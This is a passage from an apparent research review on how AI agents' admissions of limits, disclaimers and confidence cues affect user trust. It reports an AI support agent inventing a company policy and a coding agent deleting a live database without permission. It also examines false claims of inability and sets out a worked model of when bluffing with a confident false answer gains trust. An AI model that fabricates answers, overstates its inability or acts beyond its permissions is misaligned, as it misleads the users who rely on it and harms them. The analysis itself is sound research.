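| One of each, plus the effect of small changes to the photograph | 73 |

People who saw the limitation trusted individual predictions about six points more than people who saw no examples, and estimated that the predictions were more accurate. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust AI, their knowledge and their experience with similar systems. The corresponding difference on a separate 30-item scale of trust in the whole system disappeared after the same adjustment.

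The group with the higher rating had also seen two examples, so the six-point difference does not isolate the effect of admitting a limit. In a fairer comparison, people who saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration gave ratings only about two points lower, which was not a significant difference. The extra trust may therefore come from getting more information of any kind. Still, there was no sign that exposing a serious weakness drove people away, and a check showed that they had taken in the information about limits.

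More trust is useful only if people place it in correct predictions. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six measures of the system's performance, such as the share of predictions that were correct. The group that saw the limitation differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six comparisons. The set of photographs people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the system's performance, while what they saw beforehand added about 3%.

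People did not get better at judging the system over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The manager is better off here, because the west branch will eventually send in its own figure.

The demonstration also differed from an agent's report of an unreadable file because it showed that the model could be fragile in general, without identifying which of the 15 predictions were affected. The reliability score, which everyone saw, was meant to identify them.

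### Standing disclaimers

Most AI products state their limits much less vividly, with a short notice that the system can make mistakes. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a somewhat more specific notice in *AI talking science*. They asked 508 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone then read the same conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Half first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be poor.

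The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. The effect sizes (Cohen's *f*) were 0.07 and 0.06, where 0.10 conventionally counts as small. The notice slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots had much larger effects, at 0.55 on trustworthiness and 0.51 on credibility.

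More than half of participants (55%) failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources, which suggests that many didn't take the notice in. The results were much the same when the researchers left those people out, so this may not be the explanation. Greussing and colleagues also suggest that the notice was too general, or that the advice matched what people already believed and gave them no reason to think about its source.

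The information about sunscreen was correct, so the people who ignored the notice came to no harm. The experiment can't show whether the notice would have protected them from a false claim. It also measured opinions rather than actions. Denecke and Gabarron's study of medical chatbots also found no sign that disclaimers reliably led people to seek a second opinion.

A warning can work in some settings. Greussing and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Spence and colleagues made people suspicious of the accuracy of a robot that delivered news. Those people found the news less credible and were less inclined to act on it. The drawback is that a warning this strong applies to the robot's true reports as well as its false ones.

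A notice attached to every answer doesn't show the manager which totals are incomplete, even if everyone reads it. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests and can't open a needed file in 50 of them. If it gives only the notice, each answer has a 1 in 20 chance of being incomplete. If it also reports 40 of the 50 failures as they happen, only 10 of the other 960 answers are incomplete, or 1 in 96. The manager then knows which answers are affected in most cases and has good reason to rely on the rest.

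This second benefit depends on how consistently the agent reports its failures. If it reports only five of the 50, then 45 of the remaining 995 answers are incomplete, or about 1 in 22. The manager would be hardly better off than with the standing notice, and might be worse off if the five reports convinced them that the agent always mentions a missing file.

### Limits stated during a task

In the study by Khadpe and colleagues, the workers who played the travel chatbot had a fixed database of flights and hotels. When someone asked about anything else, the workers apologised and replied that they did not have that information. One participant, who had read a description implying a warm but not very competent chatbot, asked many questions it couldn't answer and later expressed a strong intention to use it again.

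Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are more tolerant of gaps in a system's knowledge when they expect less of it. This is plausible, but the researchers varied only how the chatbots were described. All the chatbots followed the same rule about missing information, so the experiment doesn't show how the apologies affected trust, or whether people would have preferred an invented answer about, say, a hotel's spa.

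The researchers also suggested that a chatbot could explain a difficulty by blaming an intermediary instead of itself or the user. For example, it might say that earlier users had meant different things by the same question, and ask the user to reword it. An agent with an access limit often has a real intermediary to blame, such as a server that is down or an account that has expired, so it can tell the truth without sounding incompetent.

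An AI support agent at Cursor, which makes software for programmers, gave customers an explanation it had no basis for. When they asked about a login fault, the agent, which signed its replies "Sam", said the company allowed only one device per user. No such policy existed. Wang and colleagues report that customers took the reply for an official statement and complained in public, and that some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. The agent could have said, "I can't see what is causing this, so I'm passing it to a colleague." That would have been less satisfying at first, but it would not have given anyone a false reason to leave. A single incident can't show how many customers would have stayed if the agent had replied this way.

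Users of agents that act on their behalf may not know which limits to ask about. Of the 695 incidents Wang and colleagues examined, 261 involved an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. These include cases where people couldn't tell what the agent could access. In another 38, users couldn't see what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One person asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, to tidy a desktop, and lost a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. These counts come from publicly reported failures, so they don't show how common such problems are in everyday use.

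The timing of a statement matters more for these agents than for a chatbot. After Replit's coding agent deleted a business's live database, it reported doing so "without permission". This was accurate, but a warning before the deletion would have been far more useful. Similarly, a manager who learns of a missing file before sending a report can still correct the total.

The study by Pochampally and colleagues shows how people react when an agent acts without telling them first. The students in the study used an agent called OpenClaw, which could read and write files and send emails. It had access to the folders and the email account that the tasks called for, so the study did not test how people react when an agent admits that it lacks access. The ratings are on five-point scales.

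| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wish for the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

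All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review. Students also rated the email as the least successful task, so its quality may explain part of the drop in trust. It less easily explains their much stronger wish for the agent to ask first.

Even harmless actions caused unease when the agent didn't mention them. Eight students were surprised that it had saved a schedule as a new file, and one complained that it had "failed to mention" this. All the participants were computer science students, who may have been more alert to such changes than most users.

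These reactions suggest that an agent should ask before working around an access limit. If the sales agent emailed the west branch for the figure in the file it couldn't open, the total would be complete and the agent would have no limit to admit. But it would have written to a colleague in the manager's name without asking, which is close to what the students disliked most. It could instead ask the manager, "I couldn't open the west branch's file. Shall I email them for the figure?" The manager can answer in a few seconds and decide whether the email is sent.

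## What happens to trust when users learn whether the answer was right

Most of the experiments described so far measured trust before participants knew whether the AI was right. In everyday use, people sometimes find out, as the manager does when the west branch sends in its sales figure. Human advisers who were confident but repeatedly wrong lost their advantage once people saw the errors. Studies of AI show a similar loss, but only where users reliably learn of the errors, and many users rarely check the answers.

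### Confident errors in a betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on repeated use. Each participant went through 60 questions, seeing an AI's answer to each one and the AI's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgment. They then learned the truth and won or lost the money. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

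The researchers used a simulated AI that was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was informative, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. A control group saw 60 of these normal answers. A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then another 45 normal ones. For a third group, the five unusual answers were right but were given with only 10% to 40% confidence.

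The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly. The group that saw five confident errors bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. Participants were betting on their own judgment of whether each answer was right, so they could have bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong. The smaller bets therefore suggest that they no longer knew how to interpret the AI's stated confidence.

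Right answers given with low confidence reduced bets much less than confident errors did, but they lowered participants' earnings almost as much. Participants went on to earn an average of 4.2 cents per question after these answers, 4.0 after confident errors, and 5.2 in the control group. An agent that expresses needless doubt may therefore lose little trust but still leave its users worse off.

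Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. This table shows earnings from the 19th question onward, by which time every group was seeing normal answers again.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
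| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident error did not significantly reduce bets, but three or more did. Recovery was very slow. People who had seen five errors judged 90% of the last 20 answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but their bets had not risen. They had apparently relearned how to interpret the AI's confidence but were still reluctant to act on it.

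The distrust also spread to other types of question. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. By analogy, if an agent gives the manager a false sales total, the manager might also trust it somewhat less to write emails.

People cope better with an AI that is consistently overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's stated confidence meant. They received feedback after every judgment. One version of the AI was right only half the time but overconfident, typically stating about 88% confidence when right and 50% when wrong. Participants who saw this version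 judged 55% of its first ten answers correctly and 87% of its last ten. The share of its errors they accepted fell from 62% to 19% by the end.

This AI still sounded surer when it was right than when it was wrong, so participants only had to raise the level of confidence they demanded. In another version, high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong. Accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The five confident errors in the betting game were harder to adjust to for a different reason, because they interrupted a pattern that held both before and after them. Users would face much the same problem with an agent that usually reports missing files but occasionally gives a false total with full confidence.

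### One answer, before and after the truth

The betting game required dozens of answers and a series of errors. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after one answer. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were AI users in the United States.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at designs for a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine's side effects. Some of its replies were marked high-confidence and others low-confidence. Everyone wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked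 its answer, so the user would not need to.

Interviewees expected to forgive an error if the chatbot had expressed low confidence, because it would have prepared them for it. They reacted strongly to the idea of an error in an answer given with high confidence. "I'll be very mad," one 17-year-old said. "And I would probably not use AI again."

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the answer versions were wrong. They recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

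Some participants saw only the answer, and others saw one of five indicators with it:

- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

After at least 30 seconds, participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. On the next screen, they learned whether the answer was right, and then they rated the chatbot again.

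Before learning whether the answers were correct, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63. The confidence indicators made an equally small difference, with answers marked as high confidence rated 3.77 and those marked as low confidence rated 3.62. Other studies found a similarly small first-impression effect for hedged answers.

The reveal had a far larger effect. The next table shows how ratings changed for participants who had seen a confidence indicator.

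| | Change in trust | Change in overall impression |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was right | +0.45 | +0.43 |
| The answer was wrong | −1.42 | −1.85 |
| The indicator showed high confidence | −0.57 | −0.81 |
| The indicator showed low confidence | −0.41 | −0.63 |

Learning that an answer was wrong lowered users' trust about three times as much as learning that it was right raised it. Before users knew the result, the type of indicator affected trust slightly, with trust highest for small labels and lowest for percentages. Afterwards, the type of indicator had no significant effect on trust or on the overall impression. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to almost two standard deviations.

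When users learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell 0.15 points more if the chatbot had expressed high confidence than if it had expressed low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confidence indicators should err on the side of caution, since a confident error breaks an expectation that the indicator created. But trust may not have ended up lower after high confidence, because it may have started higher. High confidence had raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, and if it had raised trust by a similar amount, the two groups would have ended up with about the same trust. On that reading, users who discovered an error lost the extra trust that high confidence had given them, but didn't trust the chatbot any less than if it had sounded unsure.

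That is much milder than the interviewees predicted. They were imagining errors about a medicine they might take themselves, whereas participants in the experiment read somebody else's question and did not have to act on the answer. People also do not always predict their own behaviour well, and eight interviewees under 30 are a small sample. But the experiment may have understated the effect of confidence. The second set of questions began by reminding participants whether the answer was right, which would make correctness hard to ignore. Participants also saw only one answer, and in the betting game a single confident error did not significantly reduce bets either.

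People trusted medical answers less than gardening answers, both before and after learning whether the answers were right, and the confidence indicators seemed to affect trust in medical answers less. Yet 79% of people in the survey considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, a higher share than for any other topic.

### Assistants that are always wrong

In three of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people an assistant that was wrong every time. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for an answer that the researchers had chosen. After each conversation, participants could change their minds.

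In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Assistant previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
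| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the perfect record far more often than the one that was always wrong. Without that feedback, an assistant's record made no significant difference to how often they followed it. In the second experiment, an assistant that had just given four false answers in a row still persuaded 89% of people.

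The first two experiments used a fifth question that participants had been unsure about. The third used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95% on average. On that question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, and 67% of those who knew of its perfect record still gave up their own right answer. Feedback protected people from a bad assistant but not from a rare error by a good one, when a statement of doubt would have been most useful.

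Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and falls when people see confirmed errors, rather than building up through successes. In their fourth experiment, an AI persuaded 83% of participants the first time it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for a human adviser, so a good record could do little to raise the AI's figure. The third experiment supports this conclusion less clearly, because an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of participants when they knew its record and 38% when they did not. Confirmed successes may add some trust when users have strong views of their own.

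Participants' opinions of the assistant did not always guide their behaviour. In the first experiment, those who knew it had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed it on the fifth question. They were unsure of their own answers and may have felt they had no better option. In the second experiment, people without feedback correctly sensed that the always-wrong assistant made more errors than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

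Participants also could not tell why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, the worst assistant had been told to mislead participants, but those who used it thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation.

The assistants were supposed to defend their answers, but the language models conceded in 4% of conversations. When the model did not concede, it persuaded 71% of the participants who had initially disagreed, compared with 8% when it did. An admission by the assistant can therefore have some of the same effect as outside feedback. The comparison probably exaggerates this effect, because the models conceded mainly when they were defending a false answer that was hard to argue for, or when participants resisted.

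Most participants in these experiments were students at one American university, they earned nothing for being right, and they had only five short conversations. People with money or health at stake might become suspicious sooner, but they might also wait much longer for feedback. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a diet or a job application may not learn the result for months, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

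### Who checks the answers

Users who receive no feedback can check answers themselves. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 947 of the 1,000 respondents said they sometimes checked a chatbot's answers, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot provided. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. About 81% of respondents had noticed false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, though a third of those said this happened only rarely.

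Records of behaviour show larger differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, while a browser extension recorded the websites they visited. Of these people, 82 consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did for some of the questions.

The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no significant effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They were more likely to do so if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because their checks had turned up errors. The experiment probably encouraged checking, because every question came with a web search button and participants knew the extension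 was recording their visits.

Users who check an answer may still miss an error. People who consulted other AI tools tended to answer more questions correctly, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions with confusing search results. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered that it was a mosquito.

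In everyday chats, users visibly checked or challenged an answer in 28.7% of relevant replies, and these replies were also spread unevenly across conversations. Biswas and Lin found that in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Very sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted writing help, perhaps because users can see an error at once when code fails to run.

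The answers gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that users checked it instead of accepting it were about 10% higher. This difference is small, and the study was observational, so the expressed uncertainty may not have caused it. If it did, users are less likely to catch a false answer stated confidently than one stated with doubt. Sah and colleagues similarly found that people were less inclined to check on confident human advisers.

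### When a confident false answer pays

These findings can be combined in a simple model. It is only illustrative, because it borrows numbers from experiments that were not designed for it. Suppose that an agent lacks the information it needs. If it admits this, the user's trust stays the same. If it bluffs, by giving a confident answer that is false, trust rises by *g* when the user does not notice the error and falls by *L* when the user does. If the chance of noticing is *p*, the expected change in trust from bluffing is:

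(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

This is positive, so that bluffing earns more trust than admitting the gap, when:

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, bluffing produces a net gain as long as users notice fewer than half of the errors. If the loss is three times the gain, it does so only when they notice fewer than a quarter.

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust rose by 0.45 points when participants learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. Using these as rough values, the threshold is 0.45 / (0.45 + 1.42), or about 24%.

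The value for *g* is probably too high, because it comes from participants who had been told the answer was right, whereas someone who overlooks an error has only seen a plausible answer. A more cautious choice is 0.15, the amount by which high confidence raised perceived accuracy before participants learned whether the answer was right. This lowers the threshold to about 10%.

The chance that users notice an error depends on how often they check answers and how often a check exposes the error. In everyday chats, users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of answers. If they check wrong answers at that rate and half of those checks expose the error, they notice about 14% of errors. The table shows the expected change in trust at this rate and three others.

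| Chance that the user notices the error | Expected change if *g* = 0.45 | Expected change if *g* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| 14% | +0.19 | −0.07 |
| 30% | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| 90% | −1.23 | −1.26 |

At 14%, whether bluffing helps the agent depends on which value of *g* is more accurate. The 14% is also uncertain. It leaves out checks that people make outside the chat, and users may question false answers more often than true ones. But fewer than half of their checks might succeed.

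An average rate also hides differences between users. If *g* is 0.45, each bluff would raise trust by 0.45 points in a user who never checks. If another user checks every answer and spots half of the errors, each bluff would lower that user's trust by an average of 0.48 points. In *The Decision to Verify*, almost three quarters of the participants either never checked or always checked. The same agent could therefore gain trust among the first group while losing it among the second. If trust makes people check less, the first group would become even less likely to discover the errors.

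Three changes to the model's assumptions shift the threshold or the chance of getting caught:

- **Admitting a gap may cost trust.** If an admission lowers trust by *c*, bluffing pays when *p* is below (*g* + *c*) / (*g* + *L*). With *g* at 0.45 and *c* at 0.2, the threshold rises from 24% to about 35%.
- **A confident guess may be right.** If an agent guesses correctly 70% of the time and users notice half of its errors, they catch it on only 15% of its guesses. Guessing could then earn trust even among fairly careful users.
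- **The loss may last longer than the gain.** In the betting game, bets were still low dozens of questions after the confident errors. If a discovered error lowers trust in each of the next ten answers while an unnoticed one helps only once, the threshold drops from 24% to about 3%.

The model measures only trust, so a false answer that nobody notices counts as a success even if it does serious harm. The west branch's own figure will almost certainly expose the error in the sales total, so an agent that wanted only the manager's trust would still do best to report the missing file. The same agent would have much less reason to admit a gap in a summary of a long document that the manager will never open.

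## When limitation statements backfire

An honest limitation statement can leave users worse off in two ways. They may trust the agent less, or get less use out of its answer, than the limit justifies. Or they may trust the agent or follow its advice more than its accuracy justifies, because the admission impressed or pressured them.

Either could happen to the manager who wants the sales total. If the agent replies only "I can't answer that", the manager may give up on it and add up all four branches' sales by hand, even though the agent had already read three of the files. If the agent reports that the west file is missing but has misread a figure in the south file, the manager may take the admission as a sign of careful work and not check the south total.

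A limitation statement backfires when it moves users' beliefs or actions further from what the agent's accuracy warrants, or when it wastes work the agent could have delivered. A fall in trust alone is not a backfire, since users should, for example, trust an incomplete total less than a complete one.

### Refusals without a reason

Users react worst to bare refusals. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four ways for a language model to deny a request: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something related. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting ones. One of the two studies covered technical limitations and the other covered policy restrictions, so the research is relevant both to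 agents that lack a tool and to agents that follow a rule.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied only policy refusals, but on a larger scale. Each of 480 people in the United States rated eight chatbot replies on seven-point scales. For each request, the researchers gave the participant a harmless or a harmful motive. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, was either compiling a coffee-table book or looking for jokes that might offend people. The chatbot either answered in full or responded in one of four other ways.

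| Reply | What the chatbot did | Reaction, compared with a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declined without a reason | The most negative, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again |
| Explained refusal | Declined and gave a reason | Less negative than a direct refusal |
| Redirection | Declined and offered related information | Slightly more negative than an explained refusal |
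| Partial compliance | Gave general information without stating that it was holding anything back | Less than half as negative as a direct refusal |

Explaining a refusal saves users from guessing the reason, and suggesting a next step tells them what they can do. An agent that lacks access can do both in one sentence: "The west branch's file is password-protected, so please send me the password or an unlocked copy." But Nahar and colleagues found that giving reasons for abstentions improved satisfaction when they were occasional, but not significantly when they were frequent.

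A refusal can be right even if users dislike it. In the experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, people preferred full answers whatever their motive, and those with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one. A developer who saw only the ratings would therefore conclude that the most justified refusals were the worst. The participants were playing a role, though, so real wrongdoers might react differently.

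The match between a reply and users' expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than their motive did. This fits the earlier experiments in which preparing users for an assistant's mistakes softened their disappointment. However, people who like a reply may be more inclined to say they expected it, so the match may partly result from their satisfaction.

### Doubt about correct answers

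An agent can also express so much doubt about a correct answer that the user rejects it, as some people did in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. Even users who keep the answer may waste time checking it. Suppose an agent prepares a report with 12 figures, one of which is doubtful, and each figure takes five minutes to check. A careful user needs an hour to check them all if the agent writes "some of these figures may be wrong", but only five minutes if it names the doubtful one.

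The remedy is to express doubt only about the part of the answer that is uncertain. An agent can do this easily for an access limit, because a failed attempt to open a file leaves a record. It is harder for a knowledge limit, because a language model may be unable to identify which of its statements are false. In that case, a general hedge may be the most accurate statement available, even though it takes more of the user's time.

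### False claims of inability

An agent that says it cannot do something may be wrong. It may have failed once and not tried again, or not looked for a tool it has. It may also say "I can't" when a rule forbids the action. The harm depends on whether the user learns the truth.

When an agent wrongly says it cannot do a task, a user who believes it loses help the agent could have provided. For example, a manager who is told that the agent cannot read spreadsheets may never send it one again. Trust ratings may not reflect this loss, because the manager might still think well of an agent that seems honest about its weaknesses.

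A user who disproves the claim has reason to doubt the agent's other claims. Suppose the manager thinks the agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. When an agent claims that it cannot do something, the claim is true 98% of the time if the agent is careful and 60% of the time if it is careless. Before any checks, the manager should give a claim a 79% chance of being true. One confirmed claim raises this to 84%, but one disproved claim lowers it to 62%. It would then take six confirmed claims in a row to bring it back to about 79%.

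The asymmetry arises because careful and careless agents both usually make true claims, but almost all false claims come from careless ones. Sah, Moore and MacCoun similarly found that people gave low credibility ratings to confident human advisers who were repeatedly wrong. Their finding is relevant because a statement like "I can't open that file" is usually confident. A false claim may also damage the agent's perceived integrity, because a user who easily opens the file may suspect that the agent never tried.

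These effects are inferred from how people judge advisers, and an experiment could test them directly. Participants would use an agent that wrongly says it cannot open a file. Half of them would discover that the file opens normally, and researchers would then measure whether participants believe the agent's next claim. Until then, as a precaution, agents should try an action before declaring it impossible and report what happened. "I tried twice, and the server rejected the password both times" is easier for a user to check than "I don't have access". If a rule prevents the action, the agent should name the rule.

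### Warnings that people learn to ignore

Repeated warnings can lose their value even if every one is true. People who see the same notice with every answer may stop reading it, and may then miss a warning about a particular answer because it looks like the usual notice.

A warning works only if people notice it, understand it and change what they do. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) suspects that people often don't notice AI disclaimers. The study had 52 people rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. For the paragraphs about AI, people rated the banner's influence at 3.11 on a five-point scale, which Todkar reads as possible "banner blindness".

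The evidence for this is weak. Across all topics, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. Since participants reported moderate influence even without a disclaimer, the question probably measured something else, such as general caution. Placement had no significant effect. Each person also saw only about ten paragraphs, which is little time to form a habit of ignoring warnings.

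People can also read and understand a warning without changing their behaviour. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers warned writers about specific faults, such as AI's tendency to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version to their own in 57.8% of cases. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept the distortions. Writers may think clearer prose is worth some distortion, in which case the warning still informed their choice even though it didn't change it.

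These possibilities call for different remedies. If users don't notice a warning, the agent should give it only when it applies and place it next to the affected figure. If users notice the warning but don't know what to do, the warning should include an action, such as phoning the west branch. If they understand the risk and accept it, more prominent warnings will only annoy them.

### Partial answers and redirection

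An agent can give a partial answer instead of refusing. Partial compliance was the most popular alternative to a full answer in research by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, but they defined it as a deliberately vague reply in which the agent appears cooperative and never says it is withholding anything. It is therefore not a limitation statement, and it may be popular partly because users do not realise they have received less than they asked for.

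An AI agent may do the user no harm by silently leaving out the details a dangerous request asks for, but if it gives an incomplete sales total, it needs to say what is missing. A partial answer with such a note should keep much of the appeal of partial compliance because the user still gets something useful, though pointing out the gap could make the answer less appealing. Do and Geyer give some reason for optimism, since their participants trusted biographies with visibly marked gaps as much as ones that hid the missing details behind vague wording.

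Redirection suits cases where the agent has little of the answer but can point to a source. The sales agent might reply, "I can't open the west branch's file, but its manager also posts the monthly total on the staff website." Admitting the gap first matters because redirection alone can lead users to overestimate what the agent can answer. In the experiment with the virtual shoe adviser, viewers thought the agent could answer more questions when it talked about related matters without first admitting that it did not have the answer.

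### Clarifying questions

When the user has the missing information, the agent can ask for it. This avoids the frustration of a refusal, but it can also make users less careful with the answer that follows.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

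For half of the participants, the assistant asked about two of the three preferences and then followed their choices. For the other half, it asked nothing and picked the options at random. Each participant received one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could detect such an error by comparing the reply with the list of requirements on the screen.

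| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Belief that it understood their requirements and preferences (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
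| Named the error in a faulty reply when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences were significant except the last. Ratings of general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct replies and 13 points for faulty ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept a reply but hardly any better at telling good replies from bad ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies suited people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of replies to 11%.

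A rough calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Let *w* be the share of replies that are faulty, and suppose that accepting a faulty reply costs *k* times as much as needlessly changing a correct one. The shift in acceptance helps users on balance when:

15(1 − *w*) > 13*kw*

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this holds as long as fewer than about 54% of replies are faulty. If accepting a faulty reply is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 19%, and if it is ten times as bad, to about 10%. The calculation leaves out the benefit of a better-fitting reply and treats every change to a correct reply as unnecessary, although some participants had good personal reasons for their changes. Both simplifications matter less when an error would be serious, as with a booking that the user cannot cancel.

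The questions were most harmful when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of these faulty replies, compared with 43% when the error was in the rest of the decision. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that part of the task is settled. Seeing their own choice in the reply could have the same effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

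All the questions were about preferences, so the results apply only by analogy to an agent that asks for a missing file. The manager who has just sent the west branch's file again might assume the total is now right and not notice that the agent read last year's sheet. To prevent this, the agent could say what the exchange settled and what it left open: "I've added the west branch's figure. I haven't checked whether any of the four totals include refunds."

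The researchers propose similar cues, along with extra automatic checks on the parts of an answer that the agent asked about. They also suggest prompting users to compare the answer with their requirements. They did not test these remedies, and drawing attention to an error may not be enough, because participants kept 24% of the faulty paragraphs in which they later said they had noticed the error.

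### Admissions that earn too much trust

A user can see a warning as a reason to trust the system that gives it. One participant in Todkar's study said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. A few such comments show that this reaction is possible, but not that it is common or that it changes what people do. In the larger experiment on sunscreen advice by Greussing and colleagues, a notice did not significantly affect trust.

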